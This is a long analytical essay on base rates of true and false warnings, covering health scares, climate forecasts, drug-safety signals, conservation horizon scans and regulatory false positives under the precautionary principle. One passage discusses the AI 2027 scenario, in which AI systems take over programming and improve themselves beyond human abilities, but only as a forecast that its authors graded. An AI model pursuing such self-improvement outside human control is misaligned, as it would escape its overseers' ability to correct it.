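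The clearest sign of whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if they appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. The amount and tone of the coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was true. Resources quotes Mazur's finding that "hyped" warnings, those that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicise, were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest.

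These are reasonable clues, but they come from only 31 cases, and Mazur looked for the patterns in the same cases he used to support them. A second set of warnings would be a better test. His method also risks circularity, because he judged whether a warning was true largely by the opinion of established scientific bodies, which may be readier to accept warnings from established scientific institutions.

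The most influential warning of the period, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), doesn't fit the pattern. It warned that DDT and other pesticides were killing wildlife and perhaps people. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her book also appeared when readers remembered the false alarm over cranberries and the true one over thalidomide. Someone who had applied Mazur's clues mechanically in 1962 would have given her too little credit, at least about wildlife.

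### Warnings that nobody took up

Lawless's team began with episodes that had already alarmed part of the public, so their list excluded any warning that stayed in a medical journal, whether it was true or false.

*Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur 1996) describes a true warning that had only a limited effect. Between 1917 and 1924 about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch and clock faces with luminous paint containing radium. They swallowed some of the paint when they shaped their brushes with their tongues. By 1931 eighteen had died, and others had anaemia, bone cancer or decaying jaws. From 1925 Harrison Martland published studies of the painters and warned that ten micrograms of radium in the skeleton could kill a person years later. Employers changed how the dials were painted, but few people drew the wider lesson that tiny doses of radiation could be dangerous. Doctors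 went on using X-rays for acne and infected tonsils, and decades later researchers found that the tonsil treatment had caused thyroid cancer.

Whether the public takes up a warning also depends on what else people are worried about. Mazur compared the campaign against fluoridation with the one against fallout from nuclear tests. Both warned, often in almost the same language, that small doses of a known poison would build up in the body and cause cancer. But prominent scientists and politicians supported the campaign against fallout, while psychologists dismissed opposition to fluoride as an "anti-scientific attitude". No change in fluoride itself explains why activity against fluoridation peaked in the early 1950s and in 1964, when fear of communism and socialised medicine was high, and again around 1970, when the environmental movement was beginning.

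It is hard to say whether the missing warnings would raise or lower Mazur's 58 percent. Journalists may be quicker to report a danger that already has victims, in which case the missing warnings would be false more often. But journalists may also neglect dangers that take decades to appear, as those of medical X-rays did. Mazur's finding that hype was unrelated to truth is weak evidence that publicity does not strongly favour true or false warnings. However, he compared warnings that got a lot of coverage with warnings that got less, and did not include any that got none.

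### Predictions of climate apocalypse

*Apocalypse now?* (2021) reports a very different result. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions that climate change would bring catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the predicted dates of 48 of them had passed, and none of the 48 had come true.

As with Lawless, it matters how they chose the 79 predictions. Their abstract calls them "a set of forecasts", and *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a news release from their university, describes a collection. Neither gives a rule that someone else could use to assemble the same 79, so it is safer to treat them as examples than as a complete list. Only 11 date from before 2000. People may have made fewer such predictions then, but older predictions are also harder to find.

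The predictions that are easiest to find are probably not typical. Rode and Fischbeck counted the search results for each one, and those that included no uncertainty about the date tended to have more. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their predictions, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Anyone who uses a search engine to look for failed climate predictions will therefore find a disproportionate number from confident people who are not scientists.

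The failure rate of 48 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predictions were not separate tests. All 48 were false because no climate apocalypse had occurred by the end of 2020. Some also came from the same people. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had been predicting environmental collapse since 1970, at times with what he called near certainty, and Prince Charles repeated his warning with a new date after the old one had passed. In Mazur's list, by contrast, one technology could prove harmful and the next harmless.

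The two counts also differ in what a warning had to get right. Mazur asked whether a technology posed a real threat to health and allowed 30 to 50 years to find out, so a warning could succeed in his count even if the harm was modest and arrived late. The forecasters in Rode and Fischbeck's count had to be right about a cataclysm and its date, which they set about 20 years ahead on average, both before and after 2000.

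Most of the 48 forecasters would count as right if they were scored only on whether the climate had kept warming. Fischbeck distinguishes predicting a climate event from predicting its consequences. Someone may correctly expect the sea to rise but wrongly expect apocalyptic flooding, because people can build defences or move. The score of zero applies to predictions of apocalypse by a stated date, which people could hardly ever observe coming true, so it does not measure how reliable climate science has been.

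### Drug-safety signals

Medicine has something closer to a complete log. Doctors, patients and companies send the US Food and Drug Administration reports of harm that may be due to a drug, and the agency looks for patterns in them. Every quarter it publishes a list of what it calls potential signals of serious risks and what it has done about each one. The list for April to June 2022, for instance, includes a possible drug interaction involving everolimus. As of the following February, the agency was still evaluating the need for action.

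Like Finley, the agency writes down each warning before it knows the outcome. Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed the signals that the agency listed from 2008 to 2019. According to HealthDay News (2022), there were 603 signals, and the agency had resolved 68.5 percent of them by December 2021. It had taken regulatory action on 78 percent of the resolved signals, almost always by changing the drug's label, and had taken none on the rest.

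Changing a label is easy for the agency, and a cautious regulator may add a side effect on fairly modest evidence, so a label change does not prove harm. Dhodapkar and colleagues also searched the published research on signals from 2014 and 2015. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reports that published studies supported only about a third of the agency's actions. None had support from public assessments by Sentinel, the agency's own system for studying drug safety in health records and insurance claims. The agency may have had good evidence that it did not publish, so an action without a supporting study is not necessarily a mistake.

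The share of true signals depends heavily on which of these standards one applies. The last row below assumes that the one-third figure for 2014 and 2015 also holds for the other years.

| What counts as a true signal | Denominator | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| The agency acted | The 413 resolved signals | 78% |
| The agency acted | All 603, counting unresolved signals as not true | 53% |
| The agency acted and published research supported it | The 413 resolved signals | About 26% |

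European figures depend on similar choices. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* covers 300 signals that a committee of the European Medicines Agency assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. The researchers analysed 172 of them. The committee's assessment led to a change in the drug's official product information for 101 of these, or 59 percent, and it closed the other 71 without further action. The analysis left out 20 signals that led to other regulatory action, which might follow from a more serious problem. Including them raises the share that led to action to 63 percent. It also left out 94 signals that went into separate procedures, whose outcomes could move the figure a long way in either direction.

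### Drug warnings that nobody checked

Official agencies screen their signals before listing them, but independent researchers can search the same kind of reports and publish whatever they find. They usually compare proportions. If 6 percent of the reports about one drug mention hearing loss, and only 2 percent of the reports about other drugs do, hearing loss is three times as common as expected in the reports for that drug. This may be because the drug damages hearing, because the people who take it are older, or because a newspaper story prompted more patients to report that symptom. The researchers do not know how many people took the drug, so they cannot calculate how often users lose their hearing.

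Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, identified 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs in studies published over those five years, then searched for later research on each. They found no study that confirmed any of them. For one, a possible link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, a later study of patients found no association with adverse birth outcomes. Other researchers had cited the original studies a median of seven times without testing the suspected reactions in detail.

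Hardly anyone had checked the 56, so they cannot all be counted as false alarms. Loke and colleagues had found much the same when they followed 63 published reports of individual patients with suspected drug reactions. After almost six years, researchers had not evaluated 52 of the suspicions in detail. Controlled studies supported three of the other 11. Those three were 5 percent of all 63 reports but 27 percent of the 11 evaluated in detail, and the 11 may have been the most plausible.

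This method easily produces false alarms. The databases are free, an online calculator gives the result in seconds, and researchers don't have to say in advance which reaction they expect to find. They can run hundreds of comparisons and publish only the striking ones. Even a complete list of published warnings would therefore omit the comparisons that found nothing, and without follow-up studies, nobody could use it to calculate how often warnings come true.

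### A review of a conservation forecast after ten years

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, by Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, lists 15 new issues that might affect the world's plants and animals. A group of conservation scientists and practitioners drew up the list in 2009 and has repeated the exercise every year since, looking for little-known issues that could have large effects. In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post on The Applied Ecologist blog, members of the project explain that they balance novelty against a realistic chance that the issue will materialise. They have found that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, work better than vague ones. The project's annual budget is £9,000, so keeping this kind of record need not be expensive.

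After the tenth scan, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, searched scientific journals and the news for developments in the original 15 issues. Five, including microplastic pollution, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. The share that came true is 33 percent if only widespread effects count and 73 percent if moderate ones count too. With only 15 issues, chance alone could put the second figure anywhere from about 48 to 89 percent.

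Some of these successes were not warnings that came true. The five issues with widespread effects also include synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment, either of which could help conservation. The reviewers asked whether an issue had become important, not whether it had done serious harm. Importance also depends partly on attention, and the original article, which other researchers have cited hundreds of times, may itself have drawn attention to the issues it listed.

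The reviewers were not independent either, since eight of the nine had helped write the original list. They reported three complete failures out of 15, which suggests they weren't simply praising their own work, but another group might have drawn the line between "moderate" and "low" somewhere else.

### AI forecasts graded by their own authors

In the debate over AI, the nearest equivalent to a logged warning is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over programming and then improve themselves until, during 2027, they far exceed human abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors included many checkable predictions about the years leading up to that point. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the predictions that had come due, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

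For the predictions that involved numbers, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. They arrived at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months. A strict scorer would count that prediction as failed because it missed its date, while a lenient one would count it as right about the direction and somewhat early.

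The individual results were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew to about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario had predicted valuations of that size in June. Most of the qualitative predictions seemed to be on schedule, although the authors admitted that one set had been easy because it was already true when they published it. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated the lead at two months or less.

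The authors graded themselves, and several of their choices affected the result:

- Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The authors averaged by category so that these would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a pace of 75 percent, or 84 percent using the median.
- The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of their forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.
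- They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. One of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this revision was the main reason for a very low grade on that item, and that he had not been sure how best to handle it.

They published the underlying figures, so outsiders can redo the calculation, and they disclosed the more favourable averages they had decided not to use. One reader objected to the grading of the predictions made in words, pointing out that one prediction in the scenario was that AI models would be updated "frequently", with no definition of how often that was.

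The grade changed in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project put actual progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Both gradings came before 2027, so they cover the steps that were supposed to lead to the danger but not the scenario's main warning, about AI that far surpasses people that year. Slower progress makes the predicted date less likely, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

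The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record and a simpler method. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partly right prediction counts as half. This report also grades its own predictions, and most predictions about an industry are not warnings. But readers can see all 69 predictions, including the 23 that were wrong.

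### Why the shares differ

The counts of warnings and emerging issues appear to contradict each other because the lists differ in how cases were selected and in what had to happen for a case to count as true.

| List | How a case got onto the list | What counted as true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur, 31 health warnings | It caused public controversy | Later evidence of a real threat to health | 58% |
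| Rode and Fischbeck, 48 expired predictions | Somebody predicted a climate apocalypse by a date | The apocalypse happened by then | 0% |
| Dhodapkar and colleagues, 413 resolved signals | The FDA listed it as a potential serious risk | The FDA acted | 78% |
| Loke and colleagues, 56 signals | Researchers found an unusual number of reports | A later study confirmed it | 0%, but almost all untested |
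| Sutherland and colleagues, 15 issues | Experts thought it new and potentially important | Widespread effects after ten years | 33% |

An invented example separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of how common the harm is. Suppose a regulator examines 10,000 substances. Under a lenient rule, it warns about 90 percent of the harmful ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Under a strict rule, which requires more evidence, it warns about 50 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

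| Harmful substances | Rule | True warnings | False alarms | Share true | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Lenient | 450 | 1,900 | 19% | 50 |
| 500 | Strict | 250 | 95 | 72% | 250 |
| 50 | Lenient | 45 | 1,990 | 2% | 5 |
| 50 | Strict | 25 | About 100 | 20% | 25 |

With 500 harmful substances, the strict rule raises the share of true warnings from 19 to 72 percent. A newspaper would probably praise the stricter regulator for its accuracy, although that regulator failed to warn about 250 harmful substances, five times as many as the lenient one missed. A high share of true warnings can therefore mean that people are waiting too long to give warnings.

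If only 50 of the substances are harmful, the same strict rule yields a share of 20 percent. The regulator uses the same tests with the same care, but fewer warnings are true because there is less harm to find. For the same reason, Mazur's 58 percent cannot be applied to warnings about a much rarer kind of harm, even if the people giving them are as well informed as the scientists in his study. The European Environment Agency's later review of 88 alleged false alarms, which draws partly on Mazur's work, has a further threshold because it covers only cases in which critics said that governments had acted needlessly.

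## Counting false positives in precautionary regulation

Under the precautionary principle, when an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm, authorities should act to reduce the danger before anyone has strong proof of it. The European Environment Agency illustrates the idea with the London doctor John Snow. In September 1854 cholera was spreading around Golden Square, and Snow found that almost all the 83 people who had died there in six days had drunk from the Broad Street pump. The authorities removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. Most experts still thought cholera travelled through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the bacterium until 1884.

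John Snow was right that water from the Broad Street pump was spreading cholera. If he had been wrong, removing the pump's handle would have made residents fetch water from elsewhere for a while, and probably nobody would remember it today. Critics of the precautionary principle think that governments that follow it will make many such mistakes, some of them far more expensive. Counting regulatory false positives, cases in which authorities acted against a risk that turned out not to exist, would help test that prediction.

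### The cases that nobody submitted

The Agency's first *Late lessons* volume (2001) contained only cases of neglected dangers. Its editors knew this, so they invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution. They discussed the suggestions in some detail but found none suitable.

People also recommended Lieberman and Kwon's booklet of unfounded scares, which had about 25 cases at the time. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, but those who had recommended the booklet did not accept. The Agency concluded that the cases were not robust enough. That may be true, but a critic of precaution could have had other reasons for not contributing to a book that argued for more precaution. The editors named two further candidates, a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the precautions against the millennium computer bug, but did not print a chapter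 on either.

R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the European Environment Agency volume for *Occupational and Environmental Medicine*, found the search for false positives odd. If authorities prevent something and no harm follows, the action may have been unnecessary, but he asked, "How could you tell?" His example was a drug that a company abandons early because of a worrying result in a laboratory test for genetic damage. The drug might have been harmless, but nobody will find out because no patient will take it.

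False positives are easiest to detect when authorities left some of the exposure in place or when laboratory research continued. People went on consuming saccharin for decades after a scare about it, for example, and researchers went on studying them. A count will therefore tend to miss false positives that led to complete and lasting bans.

Maynard also noticed a possible false positive in the volume itself. The European Union had banned steroid hormones as growth promoters in cattle because of public concern, against the advice of its own scientific committee and the World Health Organization. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), a chapter in the second volume, lists this ban among five precautionary actions in the two volumes' 34 case studies, and says that such actions show the value of the precautionary principle in reducing harm. But the ban could only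 have reduced harm if the hormones were dangerous, which the EU's own advisers had doubted.

### Eighty-eight accusations

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for the missing cases more systematically. Hansen and Tickner returned to the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter that lists the verdict on every case. It appeared in the European Environment Agency's second volume, which set out to fill what the Agency called an "acknowledged gap" in the first.

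The researchers searched publications and websites for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and followed up the references. They also interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had claimed were false positives. Their list cites Lieberman and Kwon for 28 of the cases and Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo* for 15. Together with books by Mazur and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, these two sources account for 51 of the 88.

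To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions:

1. Authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later scientific evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the risk they had suspected.

The phrase "high confidence" comes from a scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used, on which it means 67 to 95 percent. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but decisions to do more research and additions to a list of chemicals of concern did not.

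The researchers first looked for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there was no recent one, they turned to national bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or Britain's Royal Society. They reviewed the journals themselves only if those bodies had nothing. Following a fixed order makes it harder to pick a favourite study, and Mazur relied on an expert review of fluoride for the same reason.

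The order does not cover cases where the reviews disagree. The researchers usually treated disagreement as a reason to reject the claim of a false positive, unless there was a good explanation for the disagreement that most scientists in the field accepted. This rule follows from the demand for high confidence, but it means a few dissenting experts could keep a case out of the count.

### Why 84 of the cases failed

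Only four of the 88 passed. The counts below come from adding up the verdicts in the 2013 list.

| Verdict | Cases | Why the case received it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature had contact with it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but authorities did not act | The MMR vaccine and autism |
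| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The activity posed a different risk | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case met both conditions | Saccharin |

Two books from the 1990s argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or people. The US government's research programme reported in 1996 that most types of forest showed no known damage, but sulphur and nitrogen had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner therefore classify acid rain as a real risk.

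Someone could accept everything in the 1996 report and still think that people had exaggerated the danger. Hansen and Tickner write that critics fear both the regulation of risks that do not exist and the over-regulation of minor ones, but their definition of a false positive covers only the first. They would not count a case in which a government spent billions to prevent a small but real harm, even if the benefit did not justify the cost.

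Mobile phones are among the 32 undecided cases. By 2013 most reviews had found that using a phone for less than ten years was probably harmless, but a few small studies had reported slightly more brain tumours among people who had used one for longer. Hansen and Tickner did not think this evidence justified high confidence that phones were safe. They pointed out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer is similarly strict and had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

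The first condition excludes the warning about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* suggested that the vaccine might be connected with autism. Large studies found no connection, and in 2004 ten of the study's authors withdrew that interpretation. Few warnings of recent decades have been so clearly mistaken, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so the case was an unregulated alarm and not a false positive. Vaccination fell in Britain because of parents' decisions, which a count of regulations does not include.

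Critics had called the halt in building American nuclear power stations an overreaction to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that nuclear power has other drawbacks, including waste and cost, and that the decline began before the accident. Of 191 plants under construction, under review, on order or announced, electricity companies had delayed 57 by September 1974. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. This is good evidence that fear of accidents was not the main cause, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified. Hansen and Tickner also mention in a footnote that no law ever imposed the halt, so they could equally have called it an unregulated alarm.

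Lieberman and Kwon listed nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure bacon and ham, among the scares they considered unfounded. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also protect meat against botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture chose to reduce nitrites instead of banning them, and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the reaction that forms the carcinogens. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of these carcinogens. Hansen and Tickner consider this smart risk management, and their evidence seems to support that view.

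### The four accepted cases

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Popular theories of the time held that major epidemics came every eleven years and that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy, and both suggested that another outbreak was due. A member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the minutes contain no real discussion of this. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population.

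About 40 million of the 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The epidemic never came, and the programme probably cost around 225 million dollars, including the lawsuits that followed.

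Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what people knew at the time. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country 3.9 billion dollars. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, the programme would have been worth its cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 6 percent. Officials did have some evidence against mass vaccination. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and had concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. Storing the vaccine might have been better than using it immediately, though officials feared that they could not distribute it in time.

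The other three cases were less dramatic:

- In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in humans. The label described saccharin as a cause of cancer in laboratory animals, and that part remained true.
- Irradiation kills insects and bacteria in food. In 1968 the United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after a review found that animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, among other effects. The FDA approved no further uses until the 1980s, although several national and international committees concluded in that decade that the food was safe to eat. The verdict applies only to consumers, because Hansen and Tickner did not find similar evidence about the safety of the workers.
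- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin the crop for a second year. The blight came back as predicted but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Two of these cases, influenza and corn blight, fit the definition badly because they are natural diseases, not activities that authorities regulated because they suspected a risk. If a vaccination campaign against an epidemic that never came is a regulatory false positive, an evacuation for a hurricane that changed course should be one too, but the 88 cases include almost nothing of that kind. If responses to natural hazards don't count, only saccharin and irradiated food remain.

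All four cases are also American, and all began before 1978. The precautionary principle was only starting to take shape in Germany in the 1970s, and governments did not adopt it for the environment as a whole until the Rio Declaration of 1992. The American authorities acted cautiously, but none was following the principle as a stated policy, so the four cases provide little evidence of how often such a policy would go wrong.

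### What four in 88 measures

Of the 88 accusations that critics had made, four, or just under 5 percent, met the researchers' definition of a false positive. This is not the share of precautionary regulations that turn out to be needless, because the 88 accusations are not a sample of regulations.

Suppose governments had taken 1,000 precautionary measures and critics had attacked 88 of them, four with good reason. At least four measures would then have been needless. Another 200 might also have been needless but escaped attack because each cost little or affected few people, as removing Snow's pump handle would have. The study would have found four whether or not these others existed.

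The critics Lieberman and Kwon chose scares that had received widespread attention, rather than examining many regulations and picking the least defensible. A pointless rule about an obscure chemical would not have qualified, and the danger in a famous controversy is often at least partly real. This weakens a possible defense of the study, which is that critics presumably attack the worst examples, so if even those mostly turn out to be justified, the regulations that nobody attacked should look better still.

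The figure also changes considerably depending on how two large groups are treated. The denominator includes the 32 undecided cases, although nobody knows their outcome. The 11 unregulated alarms are not errors of regulation, but many readers who want to know how often warnings prove false would include them.

| Method of counting | False | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Hansen and Tickner count | 4 | 88 | 5% |
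| Leave out undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Count unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 88 | 17% |
| Make both changes | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Also leave out trade-offs and cases with too narrow a definition | 15 | 43 | 35% |

The figures in the last three rows are probably somewhat too high, because authorities can fail to regulate a real danger. One of the unregulated alarms was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Even so, the same 88 verdicts can yield a share of 5 percent or one several times as high, depending on whether the question is about regulations or warnings. None of the five figures is a base rate for regulations or warnings, because critics supplied the whole list.

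The undecided cases could raise the share of false positives further. A case counts as undecided even if scientists are 60 percent confident that there is no risk. If half of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and authorities had regulated all of those, there would be 20 false positives out of 88, or 23 percent.

The study is more informative about the critics. If its verdicts are right, critics had dismissed a real danger in almost a third of the 88 cases, including second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer and the destruction of the ozone layer. Of the 28 cases that cite Lieberman and Kwon, Hansen and Tickner judge six to be real risks and only two to be false positives. Most of the others are undecided or never led to regulation. This gives readers some reason to check claims that a regulation was pointless before believing them.

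### Cox's objections

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed the verdicts themselves. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called it an excellent idea to test how often the precautionary principle treats harmless things as problems, but said that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label uncertain risks as real. He listed six:

- A company's own actions had contaminated its product. This probably refers to the benzene in Perrier water, which the study classifies as a real risk. Contamination proves that something went wrong in production, but the amount may be too small to hurt anyone.
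- Scientists did not know of a level of exposure below which a substance was safe. That is different from knowing that no such level exists.
- A threat had occurred. A threat can appear and pass without doing any harm.
- Regulators had assumed a high value for a risk. Agencies often use the upper end of the plausible range in order to be careful, so the true value may be much lower.
- Regulators had assumed that children swallow contaminated soil. According to Cox, the researchers took this assumption as evidence that the dangers people feared from dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, were real.
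- A study had claimed a statistical link between an exposure and a disease. Such links can be ambiguous, and people who encounter a chemical may fall ill more often for some other reason.

Cox argued that criteria like these could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

The rule as stated in the 2013 chapter is open to this objection. It requires only a hazard and an exposure, whatever the dose. Apple seeds would meet both requirements, because they contain a compound that releases cyanide and people sometimes swallow them, but swallowing a few does no harm. The researchers may have considered doses when they judged individual cases, but the rule did not require them to.

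The evidence on aflatoxins (poisons from mould that grows on food), the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke and lung cancer is strong enough to withstand all six objections. They seem stronger for places such as Love Canal in New York State and Times Beach in Missouri, where toxic chemicals were certainly present but how much residents absorbed is hard to establish. Cox offered an alternative explanation but did not recount the cases. If ten of the 28 real risks turned out to be harmless, there would be 14 false positives among the 88 cases, or 16 percent.

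Hansen and his co-authors replied to Cox in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that their verdicts were somewhat subjective, that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, and that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is partly a policy judgment. They are still confident that genuine false positives are rare, because they examined so many cases. But a large number of cases only reduces errors that vary from case to case. If the rule for calling a risk real was too generous, as Cox believed, examining more cases would not have corrected the mistake.

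Hansen and Tickner print all 88 verdicts, and Hansen gave his reasons for them in a 2004 master's thesis at Roskilde University. Anyone who shares Cox's doubts can therefore check the verdicts case by case, which few compilers of such lists make possible.

Cancer researchers had a similar dispute soon afterwards. In 2008 Paolo Boffetta and colleagues described several probable false positives in research on the causes of cancer, and asked their profession for more "epistemological modesty". Aaron Blair and colleagues responded in 2009 with a commentary on what they called the "rhetoric of false positives". A list of mistaken findings, like a list of scares, cannot show how common such mistakes are.

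### A definition that excludes most candidates

The Scientific Alliance, a Cambridge group that opposed what it saw as excessive precaution, made another criticism in an article published by Cambridge Network. The group complained that an issue environmental groups are campaigning on cannot count as a false positive until a government has regulated it. It also said that "high confidence" was the researchers' own subjective judgment.

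The definition does exclude campaigns, as the complaint says, but it suits Hansen and Tickner's question, which was whether the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate too much. A campaign that fails to persuade a government is not an example of overregulation. The exclusion becomes a problem only when people cite the study to show that false alarms in general are rare. The MMR scare did harm without any regulation, so a report on the harm that alarms do would have to include it.

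The group also objected to particular verdicts, such as leaving genetically modified crops undecided. It wrongly objected that the chapter treats the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as an open question. The chapter describes large studies that found no association and classifies the case as an unregulated alarm.

Mazur's count helps show how much the definition excludes. He judged 13 of his 31 health warnings to be false, and the list of 88 cites his book for seven cases.

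| Warning | Verdict by Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|
| Mercury in fish | Real risk |
| Monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavouring | Real risk |
| Chemical Mace, a spray for self-defence | Unregulated alarm |
| Laundry detergents | Unregulated alarm |
| Nitrilotriacetic acid, a detergent ingredient | Risk-risk trade-off |
| Pollution from taconite, an iron ore | Too narrow a definition of risk |
| Cranberries in 1959 | "The jury is still out" |

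The citations imply that Mazur scored all seven as false alarms. If so, the two counts contradict each other on mercury in fish and MSG. They don't necessarily disagree about Mace or laundry detergents, because a warning can be false even if no government acted on it. Under the later study's rules, at most six of Mazur's 13 false alarms could be regulatory false positives, which would reduce the share of errors in his count from 42 percent to at most 19 percent.

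The cranberry scare of 1959, which concerned traces of a weedkiller, also shows how long a case can remain undecided. It still had no verdict when Hansen and Tickner published their list in 2013. Critics therefore have some reason to complain that the standard of proof is too high, but a researcher who gives a verdict on every old case will sometimes have to guess.

### Whether false positives are rarer than false negatives

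Hansen and colleagues concluded in 2007 that concern about false positives was not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. The 2013 chapter goes further and describes false positives as "few and far between as compared to false negatives".

That comparison requires a count of false negatives made in the same way, and neither publication has one. The Agency's two volumes contain 34 case studies, of which five describe precautionary action. Some of the other 29, such as the one on mobile phones, were still undecided in 2013. Even if all 29 were false negatives, the Agency chose them as histories worth telling, whereas each false positive had to pass a two-part test. If critics had chosen 29 needless regulations and the Agency had counted only the false negatives that passed a test written by its opponents, the result could easily have been reversed.

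Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives may do less damage because governments can quickly correct a needless regulation. Their own cases only partly support this. Officials recognised the errors over swine flu and corn blight within about a year, but the restrictions on irradiated food lasted from 1968 into the 1980s, and the saccharin label remained until 2000. False positives can also have useful side effects. The swine flu programme led to a national disease-monitoring system and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome. These benefits are a poor argument for the mistake, because a government could have paid for both without vaccinating 40 million people.

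The chapter offers several explanations for the small number of false positives. Companies may accuse regulators of overreacting as a strategy, whether or not a risk is real, which would fill the list with unfounded accusations. Regulators are also already reluctant to act. Hansen and Tickner describe slow procedures, court reviews, and agencies that fear legal challenges from industry. They also cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that scientists tend to prefer missing a real effect to reporting a false one.

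Governments' reluctance to act without a great deal of evidence could plausibly explain why false positives are rare, but this explanation weakens the conclusion. If it is correct, the number of false positives should rise once governments demand less evidence, as the precautionary principle recommends. In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient regulator, the lenient one gave about 20 times as many false alarms. Someone who had seen only the strict regulator's record could not have predicted how many to expect.

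The lenient regulator could still be the better choice, because it also missed fewer harmful substances. The European Environment Agency wrote in 2001 that regulators must weigh the costs of restricting innovation too much against the hazards of permitting too much. On that view, some false positives are acceptable, and supporters of precaution do not need to claim that they are rare.

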